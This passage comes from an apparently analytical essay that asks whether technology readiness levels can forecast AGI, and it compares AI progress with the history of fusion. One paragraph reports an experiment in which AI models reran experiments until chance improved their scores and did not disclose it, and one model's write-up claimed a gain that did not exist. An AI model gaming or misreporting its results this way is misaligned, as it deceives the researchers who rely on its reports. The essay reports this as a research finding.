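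Legal obstacles also caused some of the delay. Audi presented a system in 2017 that could drive in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, but struggled to sell it because the rules for such cars were unclear. Honda got approval for a similar system in Japan in 2020. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues said they would leave regulation out of their ratings, yet they cited missing laws as a reason to rate grade 4 low. It is hard to estimate a date from a readiness level that mixes technical and legal obstacles, because the two can be resolved at very different speeds.

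### When the inputs change

A technology can also lose readiness when the conditions it is used in change. Facial recognition in controlled settings was at level 9 when the COVID-19 pandemic began and people started wearing masks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested about 200 algorithms on border photographs with masks added digitally. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues report that even the algorithms developed after the pandemic began failed to match between 10% and 40% of the masked faces. They rate recognition of partly covered faces at levels 1 to 4.

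This is the main objection to using the ordinary readiness scale for AI. A system that learns from examples picks up patterns in those examples, and a test on similar examples shows only how well the patterns work there. If a share *w* of the inputs is of an unfamiliar kind, the overall error rate is

(1 − *w*) × (error on familiar inputs) + *w* × (error on unfamiliar inputs).

Suppose a system makes errors on 1% of bare faces and 40% of masked ones. A test without masks would measure a 1% error rate and give no sign that the rate would be 20.5% at an airport where half the people wear masks.

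Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a military AI prototype can reach technology readiness level 7 by working in its operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A vision system trained mostly on desert terrain, for example, may struggle in a jungle. They add that the limits of an AI system are hard to anticipate, unlike the failures of mechanical systems, which are usually predictable and repeatable.

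*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) proposes grading trust separately from technical readiness for spacecraft that make their own decisions, because they are hard to test. Their software must cope with a wide and poorly defined range of circumstances, but engineers can't fully recreate space on Earth, and a mistake during a test in orbit could cause a collision.

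Under NASA's rule, a proven system drops to level 5 in a new environment, but this helps only if somebody notices that the environment is new. A mask is easy to see, but people may miss a gradual change in what customers ask or how an enemy hides its vehicles. Training on more varied data makes failures in new environments less likely, though it cannot prove that none remain.

### Scales made for machine learning

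Several groups have rewritten the readiness levels with this problem in mind. The best known version began with *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020) and appeared in full in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022). It has ten levels because it adds a level 0 for research that has produced ideas and sound mathematics but no experiments. In an earlier draft, *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), a project must pass a review at each level and keep a record called a TRL Card. As in NASA's method, the least mature component sets the level of the whole system.

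The scale also allows a project to move backwards, which Lavin and colleagues call a "switchback". A team that discovers a flaw in its data can return to an earlier level and work forward again. This describes machine learning more honestly than a scale that only goes up, but it makes dates harder to predict. Suppose a team at level 5 needs a year for each attempt to reach level 6 and succeeds two times in three. After each failure it drops to level 4 and spends a year getting back. The expected time *E* from level 5 to level 6 is then

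*E* = 1 + ⅓ × (1 + *E*), so *E* = 2 years.

A plan that ignored the switchbacks would allow only one year.

Cruise, for example, was already carrying paying passengers in driverless taxis when California suspended its permit in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in 2024.

Medical researchers have adapted technology readiness levels to grade AI systems. In *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a review of AI for a treatment that uses electrodes in the brain, two reviewers graded each study independently. A system tested on existing patient records could reach level 4. Level 6 required data collected from new patients under a stated plan, and level 9 required use in several hospitals or approval by a regulator. A system therefore rates higher when there is evidence of how it handles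 unfamiliar inputs.

Browne and Bailey propose keeping staged levels but adding five tests that a military system must pass:

- Alignment: it behaves as its commanders intend, within legal and ethical limits.
- Justified confidence: test results support trusting it in varied and difficult conditions.
- Governance: somebody is responsible for it and monitors it after deployment.
- Data readiness: the training and test data cover the conditions it will meet.
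- Human readiness: its operators know how to use it and when to doubt it.

The proposal covers narrow military systems, not AGI. In related case studies by Browne and others, commercial products at level 9 scored as low as 1 on the new scale. But a score of 1 might mean either that the technology is unreliable or that nobody has trained its operators, problems that would take very different amounts of time to fix. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) distinguishes these problems by assessing the institution separately from the technology, including whether the institution has the data-sharing agreements and human oversight that a particular AI system needs.

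### RAIL, an automatic classifier

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, tried to automate readiness grading. They first combined the Joint Research Centre's levels, Lavin's scale and a third set of criteria into one nine-level scale.

| Level | Evidence required | Level on Lavin's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principles formulated, no experiments | 0 |
| 2 | Exploratory experiments on sample or artificial data | 1 |
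| 3 | Tests on benchmarks with defined measures | 2 |
| 4 | Components working together in a controlled setting | 3 |
| 5 | Tests on real, representative data | 4 |
| 6 | Demonstration as part of a larger workflow | 5 |
| 7 | Prototype working in its actual setting | 6 to 7 |
| 8 | Complete system, verified and certified where necessary | 8 |
| 9 | Sustained operation with monitoring and maintenance | 9 |

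The last row addresses the problem of changing inputs. A system that is in use but not monitored stays at level 8.

RAIL reads a written description of a project and grades it with a panel of language models. One model finds the most realistic setting in which the project has worked and proposes a level, *ℓ*. Six others each look for one kind of weakness, such as poor data or unclear legal rights to use it. Each of the six sets a cap, *c*, of 9 if the description mentions no such weakness, or of 6 or 4 if it does. Ordinary program code then calculates

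level = min(*ℓ*, *c*₁, …, *c*₆, *ρ*),

where *ρ* is 7 for a project in a regulated field without certification and 9 otherwise. A final model can lower the result but not raise it.

Vasquez and colleagues tested the system on ten graduate theses from one Mexican institute. For comparison, they had a single language model grade the same theses on three scales.

| Scale and method | Average level | Range |
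|---|---|---|
| Original scale, single model | 4.7 | 4 to 6 |
| Joint Research Centre version, single model | 6.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Unified scale, single model | 4.7 | 3 to 5 |
| Unified scale, RAIL panel | 4.5 | 3 to 5 |

With the same language model doing all the grading, switching from the original scale to the Joint Research Centre's version raised the average by 1.5 levels and moved two theses up by three. In one case, the model gave level 7 to an algorithm that had reconstructed a single object with a real camera, even though its assessment included the caveat that one object was little evidence of generality. Vasquez and colleagues argue that the higher grades are inflated, which is plausible because few theses end with a prototype in operation. But they had no expert grades for comparison, so the test cannot show which method is most accurate.

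RAIL caught a problem that the single model had missed. A thesis on detecting tomatoes stated that its test data were unbalanced, and the panel lowered the project's level from 5 to 4. But when the grade is the lowest of many verdicts, one mistakenly low verdict makes it too low. If each of the six models that look for weaknesses raised a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 26% of projects would get at least one undeserved cap.

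Vasquez and colleagues describe an earlier system that provides the closest comparison with human judgement. Betancourt and others trained its language models on about 2,500 examples of readiness grading. On eight real prototypes, its ratings matched the experts' four times and were one level off three times.

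## Whether AGI has its scientific foundations

The Joint Research Centre could grade translation software and cleaning robots because engineers had already built some. Nobody has built an AGI, and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone knows the principles for one. Level 1 of the readiness scale requires that somebody has observed and reported the basic principles. If general intelligence depends on an undiscovered principle, AGI belongs at the unofficial "TRL 0", with fundamental research. If existing methods are enough, it could be as high as level 5, depending on what it has to do. Neither grade determines when AGI will arrive, and some people who think a key discovery is missing still expect it within 25 years.

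### A grade of 2 out of 9

In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the technology research firm Envisioning rates AGI at level 2, labelled "Theoretical", and artificial intelligence as a whole at level 8. It gives no evidence for either rating.

NASA's level 2 requires a written account of an application's feasibility and benefit. Many people have described the benefits of AGI, but its feasibility is harder to establish. Envisioning treats it as an open question, noting that some researchers think larger versions of existing designs will be enough, while others expect to need fundamental breakthroughs.

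Level 2 is the wrong rating whether or not existing designs are enough for AGI. If they are, years of experiments with them already amount to a proof of concept, which is level 3 or higher. If AGI needs a breakthrough in basic principles, it hasn't reached level 1. Envisioning's timeline of "from decades to never" also doesn't follow from the rating, and it leaves out the many forecasters who expect AGI within a few years.

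### The case that something is missing

Sceptics point to things people do easily and AI systems do badly or not at all. Six problems come up often:

- Continual learning: people keep learning at work, but developers normally freeze a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, when training ends.
- Data efficiency: a person can pick up a concept from a few examples. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar started by imitating 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game.
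- Generalization: people can often cope with situations unlike any they have met before.
- Hierarchical planning: making a sandwich includes fetching bread, which includes walking to the kitchen without stepping on the cat.
- Learning from video: a program can assign a probability to every possible next word, but there is no comparable list of everything that might happen next in a video.
- Reliability: some jobs need a success rate of 99.999%, and 90% is useless.

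Such a list shows that today's systems are incomplete, but not whether fixing each weakness would take new science, a larger model or ordinary engineering. Some of these gaps have narrowed without any new theory of intelligence. AI agents now plan and carry out long software tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three recent models improved substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game, which no earlier model had done. This is still far short of an employee's ability to build up experience over ten years.

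In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with fellow researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas. In his account, evolution found them by trying a huge variety of designs over a very long time, with detailed feedback on how well each one worked, while human researchers have found only a few. He thinks the performance of current AI is weak evidence that researchers have found the rest, because a machine can produce impressive results without the understanding a person would need to produce them.

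*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (Benson-Tilsen, 2023) later added the example of a search engine. Someone who didn't know how search works might type a few words, see a superb poem appear, and conclude that computers had learned to write poetry. Benson-Tilsen suspects that language models get their concepts in a similarly second-hand way. He argues that children largely work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it.

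Demski agreed that the models of the time did badly on new problems. They could explain textbook mathematics well, but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in an unfamiliar way. He expected AI companies to fix such weaknesses, because they had already changed their methods twice. The earliest language models only imitated human writing, which limited how good they could get. From 2022, companies also trained models on people's ratings of their answers, which raised the limit to whatever people could recognise as good. From 2024, they used problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many chains of reasoning, and training strengthens the ones that lead to correct answers. Human judgement no longer limits how good the models can get, at least on such problems.

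Demski also cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. The models matched GPT-2, which dates from 2019. That shows data efficiency can improve a lot within the existing approach, though GPT-2 was far from AGI.

At an earlier live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, a listener objected that fixing one weakness after another never shows that none remain. Demski answered that AI developers can fail and try again as often as they like. He said they also don't have to fix everything themselves if AI becomes good enough at research to take over the job. Benson-Tilsen objects that this assumes progress on familiar tasks will carry over to truly new ones, and asks why it should.

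Two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also think something fundamental is missing, and each has started a company to supply it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun regards language models as a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", which predict the physical consequences of actions. In Seoul in October 2026, he argued that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is much less predictable, according to *"AI Godfather" Yann LeCun* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home. His evidence was that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The comparison is a little unfair, since the teenager has already spent more than 15 years learning how objects move, but LeCun would reply that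 this is the knowledge a world model should have.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has a different complaint. *The Father of Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, 2026) reports his view that language models have no goals, cannot judge for themselves whether a statement is true, and are running out of good human data. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives his estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. His new company is working on a system that would learn in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). His complaint about goals applies best to models that only imitate text. Training on problems with checkable answers does supply a reward, though developers choose the problems and the model stops learning when training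 ends.

LeCun and Sutton agree that language models are not enough, but disagree about what to add. Hu (2026) reports in *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton* that Sutton called it extremely narrow to treat world models as low-level physics simulators. He wants a model that can answer questions such as whether taking a job would make him happy. Both men have companies to promote, as do the people who say language models are enough. But many researchers with less at stake also doubt that scaling will suffice. In a 2025 survey of researchers, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

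### Scaling laws

The best evidence that AI already has a scientific principle is the scaling law, a measured regularity linking a model's prediction error to its size, training data and computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Here *L* is the model's average error when it predicts the next word or part of a word, *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of words and word parts in the training text. The first fraction shrinks as *N* grows, and the second shrinks as *D* grows. Halving the first takes almost 8 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 12 times as much text. The error never falls below 1.69, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.

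Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 models, most of them far smaller than the largest of the day, and used the results to design a new one. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion words and word parts, for which the formula gives an error of 1.99. For a similar amount of computing, the formula gives a lower error, 1.94, for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion words and word parts. DeepMind built this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

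NASA asks for this kind of evidence at level 3, where experiments must confirm predictions of key parameters. But the parameter here is error in predicting text, and an AGI has to do much more than predict text. The formula doesn't show how low the error must be for a model to run a company, or whether any error would be low enough. It also doesn't cover learning after training or the effect of rewards, and it doesn't establish that enough text exists.

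No accepted theory determines the numbers in the formula, either. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, later refitted Hoffmann's data and got noticeably different numbers. Steven Byrnes (2025) points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that even two existing neural network designs follow different curves, so a new kind of learning algorithm could follow yet another. Scaling laws let engineers predict how a known design will improve on a known measure. They support level 3 for AGI only if we also assume that reducing error far enough produces all the other abilities.

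Demonstrations make that assumption more believable. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The same model also writes software and operates a computer, whereas earlier AI needed a separate program for each job. Benson-Tilsen's search engine is a good warning against trusting any single impressive result, but it becomes less persuasive as one method succeeds at more unrelated tasks, including games its developers kept out of the training data.

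### Systems that work before anyone understands them

Developers might not need a theory of intelligence to build AGI. Evolution produced human intelligence without one, and steam engines and aeroplanes worked before scientists could fully explain them. Developers of language models have often discovered what a model could do only after training it.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to Benson-Tilsen's 2023 essay, argues that this kind of tinkering is likely to work when researchers have recently acquired new parts to experiment with, because a simple and powerful combination may still be untried. Once they have tried many combinations and no new parts have appeared for a while, further progress probably needs better understanding. Nesov thought AI had plenty of untried parts in 2023, and the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 fit that description well.

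Another reply is that evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, so there can't be too many separate hard problems to solve. Evolution's success shows that general intelligence is possible, but it's a weak guide to how soon people will build it, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years and ran across a whole planet.

The readiness scale is poorly suited to a technology that works before anyone can explain it, because NASA also asks for confirmed predictions. A strict assessor would give such a machine a low grade until someone explained it, even if people already used it every day. A forecaster who relied on that grade would have been surprised when the machine went on sale.

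How much current methods would have to change also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares AI methods to a family tree and considers how far back AGI and today's language models would share an ancestor. Its landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design behind language models in 2017, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022, and extended reasoning in 2024. AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one. If it also uses deep learning, the missing idea may be closer in scale to the transformer than to the invention of neural networks.

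The shrinking gaps between those dates may exaggerate how much progress is accelerating, because people remember minor advances from the last few years but only the major ones from the 1960s.

### The Riemann proof and a failed experiment

Two results from late 2026 seem to support opposite answers to whether AGI has its scientific foundations. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks, including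 one with an independently written program, and found no errors.

The Riemann proof is very hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only repeat what people have already written. It settles a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, and it contains none of the basic logical mistakes that Demski had complained of usually finding when he asked a model to prove something new.

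The claimed proof is weaker evidence that AI can work without human direction. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises reports that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work and that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Mathematics also has the advantage that a computer can check each step. LeCun had already said that language models suit mathematics, so the proof doesn't contradict him.

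The proof is also an example of a result that came before its explanation. Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove, and he describes it as a work in progress.

The other result comes from a test of whether AI can do AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced this method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

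GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count. The figure fell to 15% once Owen and Bye accounted for the method slowing training and excluded improvements that came from repeated runs. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one. Both models had rerun almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither reported this properly.

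GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, but still did worse than the original. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper to read. The models therefore had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

The test covers a single invention, which Owen and Bye knew had succeeded. Most human research projects don't match the best recent paper either. Without results from human teams given the same task and budget, it is hard to tell how bad 15% is. Still, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It finds that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, which it often isn't in research.

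The two results are consistent if AI is strongest where a program can check the answer. LeCun could attribute this pattern to the way language models work, while Demski could say that companies have trained models most heavily on checkable problems and will work on the others later. If models improve steadily at open-ended research without a new kind of learning, Demski's explanation will look more plausible.

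Benson-Tilsen has named three achievements that he didn't expect from AI soon: inventing many mathematical concepts that mathematicians value, doing insightful science on its own, and matching the language models of the time with 300 times less training data. The Riemann proof may contain such concepts, but mathematicians won't know until they understand it. The Epoch test suggests that AI can't yet do insightful science unaided. BabyLM suggests progress towards the third achievement, but only at the level of a much weaker model.

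### Measuring ability instead of readiness

Some researchers measure how capable an AI system is and leave maturity aside. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme in *Levels of AGI* (2023) that compares a system with people:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Ordinary software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
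| 3: Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system gets one grade for a narrow task and another for general ability, which covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A chess program can therefore be superhuman at chess and have no general grade. In 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at level 1 for general ability and thought no system had reached level 2.

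*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems out of 10 on each of ten abilities and adds the scores. GPT-5 scored 57 in 2025, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models would probably score higher. But a system could reach 90 and still be unable to remember anything it learned the day before. A readiness assessment would instead give the system the grade of its weakest critical part.

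The scorecard measures how much of human ability a system has, and the readiness scale measures how far engineers have tested it on the way to real use, so a system can rate high on one and low on the other. A pocket calculator is at readiness level 9, but its superhuman ability is limited to arithmetic. A secret laboratory system that matched experts at everything would have a very high capability score but would be only at readiness level 4, because nobody would have tested it outside the laboratory.

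### Three grades for AGI

The scale needs a definite target, and different targets depend on different technologies. The grades below assume for now that existing methods are enough. They are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably move any of them by a level or so.

| Target | Part that sets the grade | Level now | Level that completes the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory capability | Lasting memory and learning | 3 | 4 |
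| Affordable remote worker | Dependable work across whole jobs | 5 | 8 |
| Full automation, including physical work | General manual work | 2 | 6 |

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult. If AGI is treated as a laboratory capability, it can meet that definition however much it costs to run. Language and reasoning are very mature, so AGI's readiness level depends on memory and learning. The models that improved over ten board games are a proof of concept, which is level 3. AGI as a laboratory capability is only one level away, because it would exist once all the parts worked together in a laboratory, which is level 4.

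An affordable AI remote worker would have to pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test for desk work, which requires the AI to be on the market. It might not need to learn as humans do, because a company could have it reread detailed notes before each task. Agents already do some paid work, so their components are at technology readiness level 9 for narrower uses. But entire jobs count as a new environment, so the agents drop back to level 5 under NASA's rule.

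Recent tests give no reason to raise that grade. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the organisation's standard for an employee. The best score was only 12% on *GDPx*, a set of demanding tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design that Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) released in November. *GDPx* is difficult by design, so this score doesn't mean that AI can do 12% of these jobs.

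Full automation also includes nursing, plumbing and all other manual work. The Joint Research Centre put general housework at level 1 in 2022, and grading full automation at level 2 allows for some progress since then. Envisioning also graded AGI at level 2, although its description of AGI covers only cognitive abilities. Grace and colleagues define the full automation milestone by feasibility, so a prototype that worked in realistic conditions, which is level 6, would be enough.

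The remote worker has the highest grade but needs three more levels, while the laboratory system has a lower grade and needs only one more. Their ranking therefore depends on whether an assessor counts the levels reached or the levels remaining.

The grades change again if Sutton is right that lasting learning needs a different kind of system. The laboratory capability and full automation would both drop below level 1, while the remote worker might stay at level 5 if notes can adequately substitute for learning. Whether Sutton is right is the biggest disagreement hidden in any single rating of AGI, and applying the scale more carefully can't resolve it.

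### From a missing idea to a date

Byrnes accepts that AGI's scientific foundations are missing, but he doesn't conclude that AGI must be far away. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, and that AGI will need a learning algorithm more like the brain's. He expects it in "probably 5 to 25 years" from when he wrote, or roughly 2030 to 2050, and stresses that nobody knows.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units with a similar structure, and it supports language, movement, science and business. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found, despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

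He expects very rapid progress once somebody finds the new method. After it first looks relevant to AGI, he allows between zero and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, and at most about two calendar years. He thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough, so whoever had the idea wouldn't need to build huge data centres. On this view, most of the wait comes before the discovery, when there is little visible progress to measure.

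A reply beneath his essay disputes this. The core ideas of language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet engineers needed years to make them work well. Early versions of a new method would probably be weak, and companies would combine them with language models, so progress would be more gradual. Gradual progress seems more likely than Byrnes's two years, since most of the technologies in the NASA records also stalled after their principles were known. A longer development period would delay AGI, but it doesn't show that the discovery itself is far off.

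Missing scientific foundations do not necessarily mean that AGI will arrive later. Suppose one forecaster thinks the principles are known but the engineering will take 25 years. Another thinks one principle is missing, has a 5% chance of being discovered each year, and would then take two years to develop. The discovery has about even odds of arriving within 14 years, so the second forecaster gives AGI about even odds of arriving within 16 years, well before the first forecaster expects it.

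Byrnes similarly used the Riemann hypothesis in 2025 to argue that a valuable idea can stay hidden for a long time. A proof would have brought fame and a million dollars, but nobody had found one. About 17 months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis. The example still supports his claim, but it also shows that a long record of failure is a poor guide to how much longer a search will take. It also makes it more plausible than Byrnes expected that AI could help find such ideas, since he had put language models in the same category as ordinary research software.

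Others who think something is missing give very different dates. Sutton said in July 2026 that nobody could yet build his proposed design and that AGI might be 5, 10 or 20 years away. The same day, according to *A Conversation with Sutton* (Jin, 2026), he gave the industry's median estimate as 2040, which could be 10 years too late or 20 years too early. In 2023, Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI within about 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%.

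Much of the gap between Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen may come from how many ideas they think are missing. Byrnes expects one fairly simple core, while Benson-Tilsen expects a collection of ideas. If AGI needed ten separate discoveries, each with a 5% chance per year, and researchers pursued them all at once, it would take about 53 years to reach a 50% chance of having all ten, compared with 14 years for a single discovery. This calculation assumes the discoveries are independent, but they may not be. Language models brought progress on four problems that the Joint Research Centre had charted separately, and another advance like that could supply several of Benson-Tilsen's missing ideas at once.

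## Comparisons with fusion, the atomic bomb, flight and the Moon landing

Nobody knows how many new ideas AGI still needs, so people often estimate its arrival by comparing it with earlier technologies. Fusion power suggests a wait of many decades. The atomic bomb and the aeroplane suggest that AGI could arrive a few years after leading experts say it is far off. People can get almost any date by choosing a suitable comparison, but the histories are still useful for working out what makes a technology slow to develop.

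### The fusion argument

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Logan Zoellner's *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* (2021), a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away. The post describes the two technologies under the labels A and B and asks readers which they would expect first. In Zoellner's description, fusion scientists fully understand the physical laws, agree that a blueprint will work, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. AGI researchers disagree about the underlying rules and generally think that existing blueprints will fail at any scale, and their largest projects cost only tens of millions.

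Commenters objected to this on several grounds. One said that fusion keeps turning out harder than experts expect, while AI keeps turning out easier. Zoellner answered that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. Both had a point. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, while the Joint Research Centre's 2022 ratings for translation were much too pessimistic. Since the errors in AI have changed direction over time, a forecaster can't simply adjust today's estimates to correct for the most recent error.

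Another commenter objected that Zoellner had compared the cost of a whole reactor with the cost of training one AI model. The commenter said the fair comparison was with everything AI researchers spend on chips over a similar number of years. This was a good objection even in 2021, since Microsoft alone had invested $1 billion in OpenAI two years earlier. The commenter added that funding mostly reflects what politicians and the public think, and that their opinions are poor evidence about the technology.

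Another proposed comparison is Hitler's plan to link European cities by railways with rails three metres apart. Nobody built it, even though it needed no dramatic new technology and people have since landed on the Moon and developed smartphones. Because Germany lost the war, the plan is weak evidence about how long engineering takes, but it does show that a feasible design can go unbuilt for reasons unrelated to engineering.

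Another reply distinguished releasing energy from controlling it. The United States released fusion energy on a large scale in 1952, when it tested the first hydrogen bomb, but nobody has yet controlled fusion well enough to run a power station. The commenter thought AGI might be more like the bomb, because it would sustain itself once achieved. The commenter also gave a reason to expect the opposite. Stars produce fusion on their own, but as far as anyone knows, intelligence has appeared only on Earth.

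AGI is more like the atomic bomb if it is defined as a laboratory system that has to match a well-educated adult only long enough for researchers to test it. If it is defined as an AI remote worker, it is more like a fusion power station, because it has to do its job every day at an acceptable price, and fusion engineers have found that kind of dependability very hard to achieve.

Zoellner's strongest premise is that physicists know the laws of fusion. As one commenter noted, those laws also let them work out how hard it is. The British engineer John Lawson derived the basic condition in 1955. In its modern form, a plasma (a gas so hot that its atoms have come apart) of deuterium and tritium, the easiest fuel to fuse, keeps itself hot without outside heating when

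*n* × *T* × *τ* ≥ about 3 × 10²¹.

Here *n* is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, *T* is the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (one kiloelectronvolt is about 11.6 million °C), and *τ* is the number of seconds the plasma holds its heat. At 15 kiloelectronvolts and 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, the plasma has to hold its heat for two seconds. Engineers can therefore measure how far a reactor falls short of the requirement.

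AGI has no such formula. The missing laws mainly make the wait for AGI more uncertain, though Zoellner treats them as a reason to expect a longer one.

### Fusion and AI since 2021

Zoellner also gave fusion less than even odds of achieving "positive energy" by 2035. Thirteen months later, on 5 December 2022, lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California heated a fuel pellet that released 3.15 megajoules, more energy than the lasers had delivered, as Physics World's *National Ignition Facility demonstrates net fusion energy gain in world first* reported. The record has since risen to 8.6 megajoules, produced using 2.08 megajoules of laser light, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility.

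The record shot still released far less energy than a power station would need. Firing the lasers takes roughly 300 megajoules of electricity, about 35 times what the shot released. A power station would also have to fire several times a second, and wear is already a problem at the facility. Brunton (2026) reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy.

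The blueprint in Zoellner's argument was ITER, a reactor that 35 nations are building in southern France. ITER is a tokamak, which uses magnets to hold plasma in a ring. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), construction began in 2010 with the first plasma due in 2018, but ITER's council later moved that date to 2025. US ITER (2026) now gives 2034 for the start of research and 2039 for full-power operation with deuterium and tritium.

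If the 2034 start replaces the first plasma of the original plan, an eight-year schedule has grown to 24 years. That slippage of 200% is close to the worst case that Dubos and colleagues calculated for spacecraft programmes starting at level 4. The comparison is a little harsh, because ITER's managers intend to have a more complete machine in 2034 than they once planned for the first plasma. But when Zoellner wrote, ITER was due to burn its full fuel in 14 years, and five years later that date is still 13 years away.

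Assembly of the ITER tokamak has gone better recently. Workers installed the sixth of nine large modules in July 2026, almost six months early, and the seventh in November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

ITER will generate no electricity even if it succeeds. It aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of plasma heating, and World Nuclear News reports that ITER may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to operate. A power station that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would get only 200 megawatts from ITER's 500.

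Knowing the laws of fusion has also not been enough to predict what a reactor will do. Fusion creates fast helium nuclei called alpha particles, and for decades physicists were unsure how these would affect the turbulence that drains heat from the plasma. *The power plant players unlocking the grid* (Camp, 2026) describes new simulations which suggest that the alpha particles help.

Private companies are trying to overtake ITER. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) sets out the case for SPARC, a smaller tokamak built by Commonwealth Fusion Systems. In August, the company expected it to start operating within months. Its designers aim for more than ten times as much fusion energy as heating energy. The company says outside physicists worried only about whether it could build the powerful new magnets, which it has since built and tested. This account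 is encouraging, but the company was raising money when it gave it. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) is sceptical of the industry's promises, including one by Helion, another start-up, to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028.

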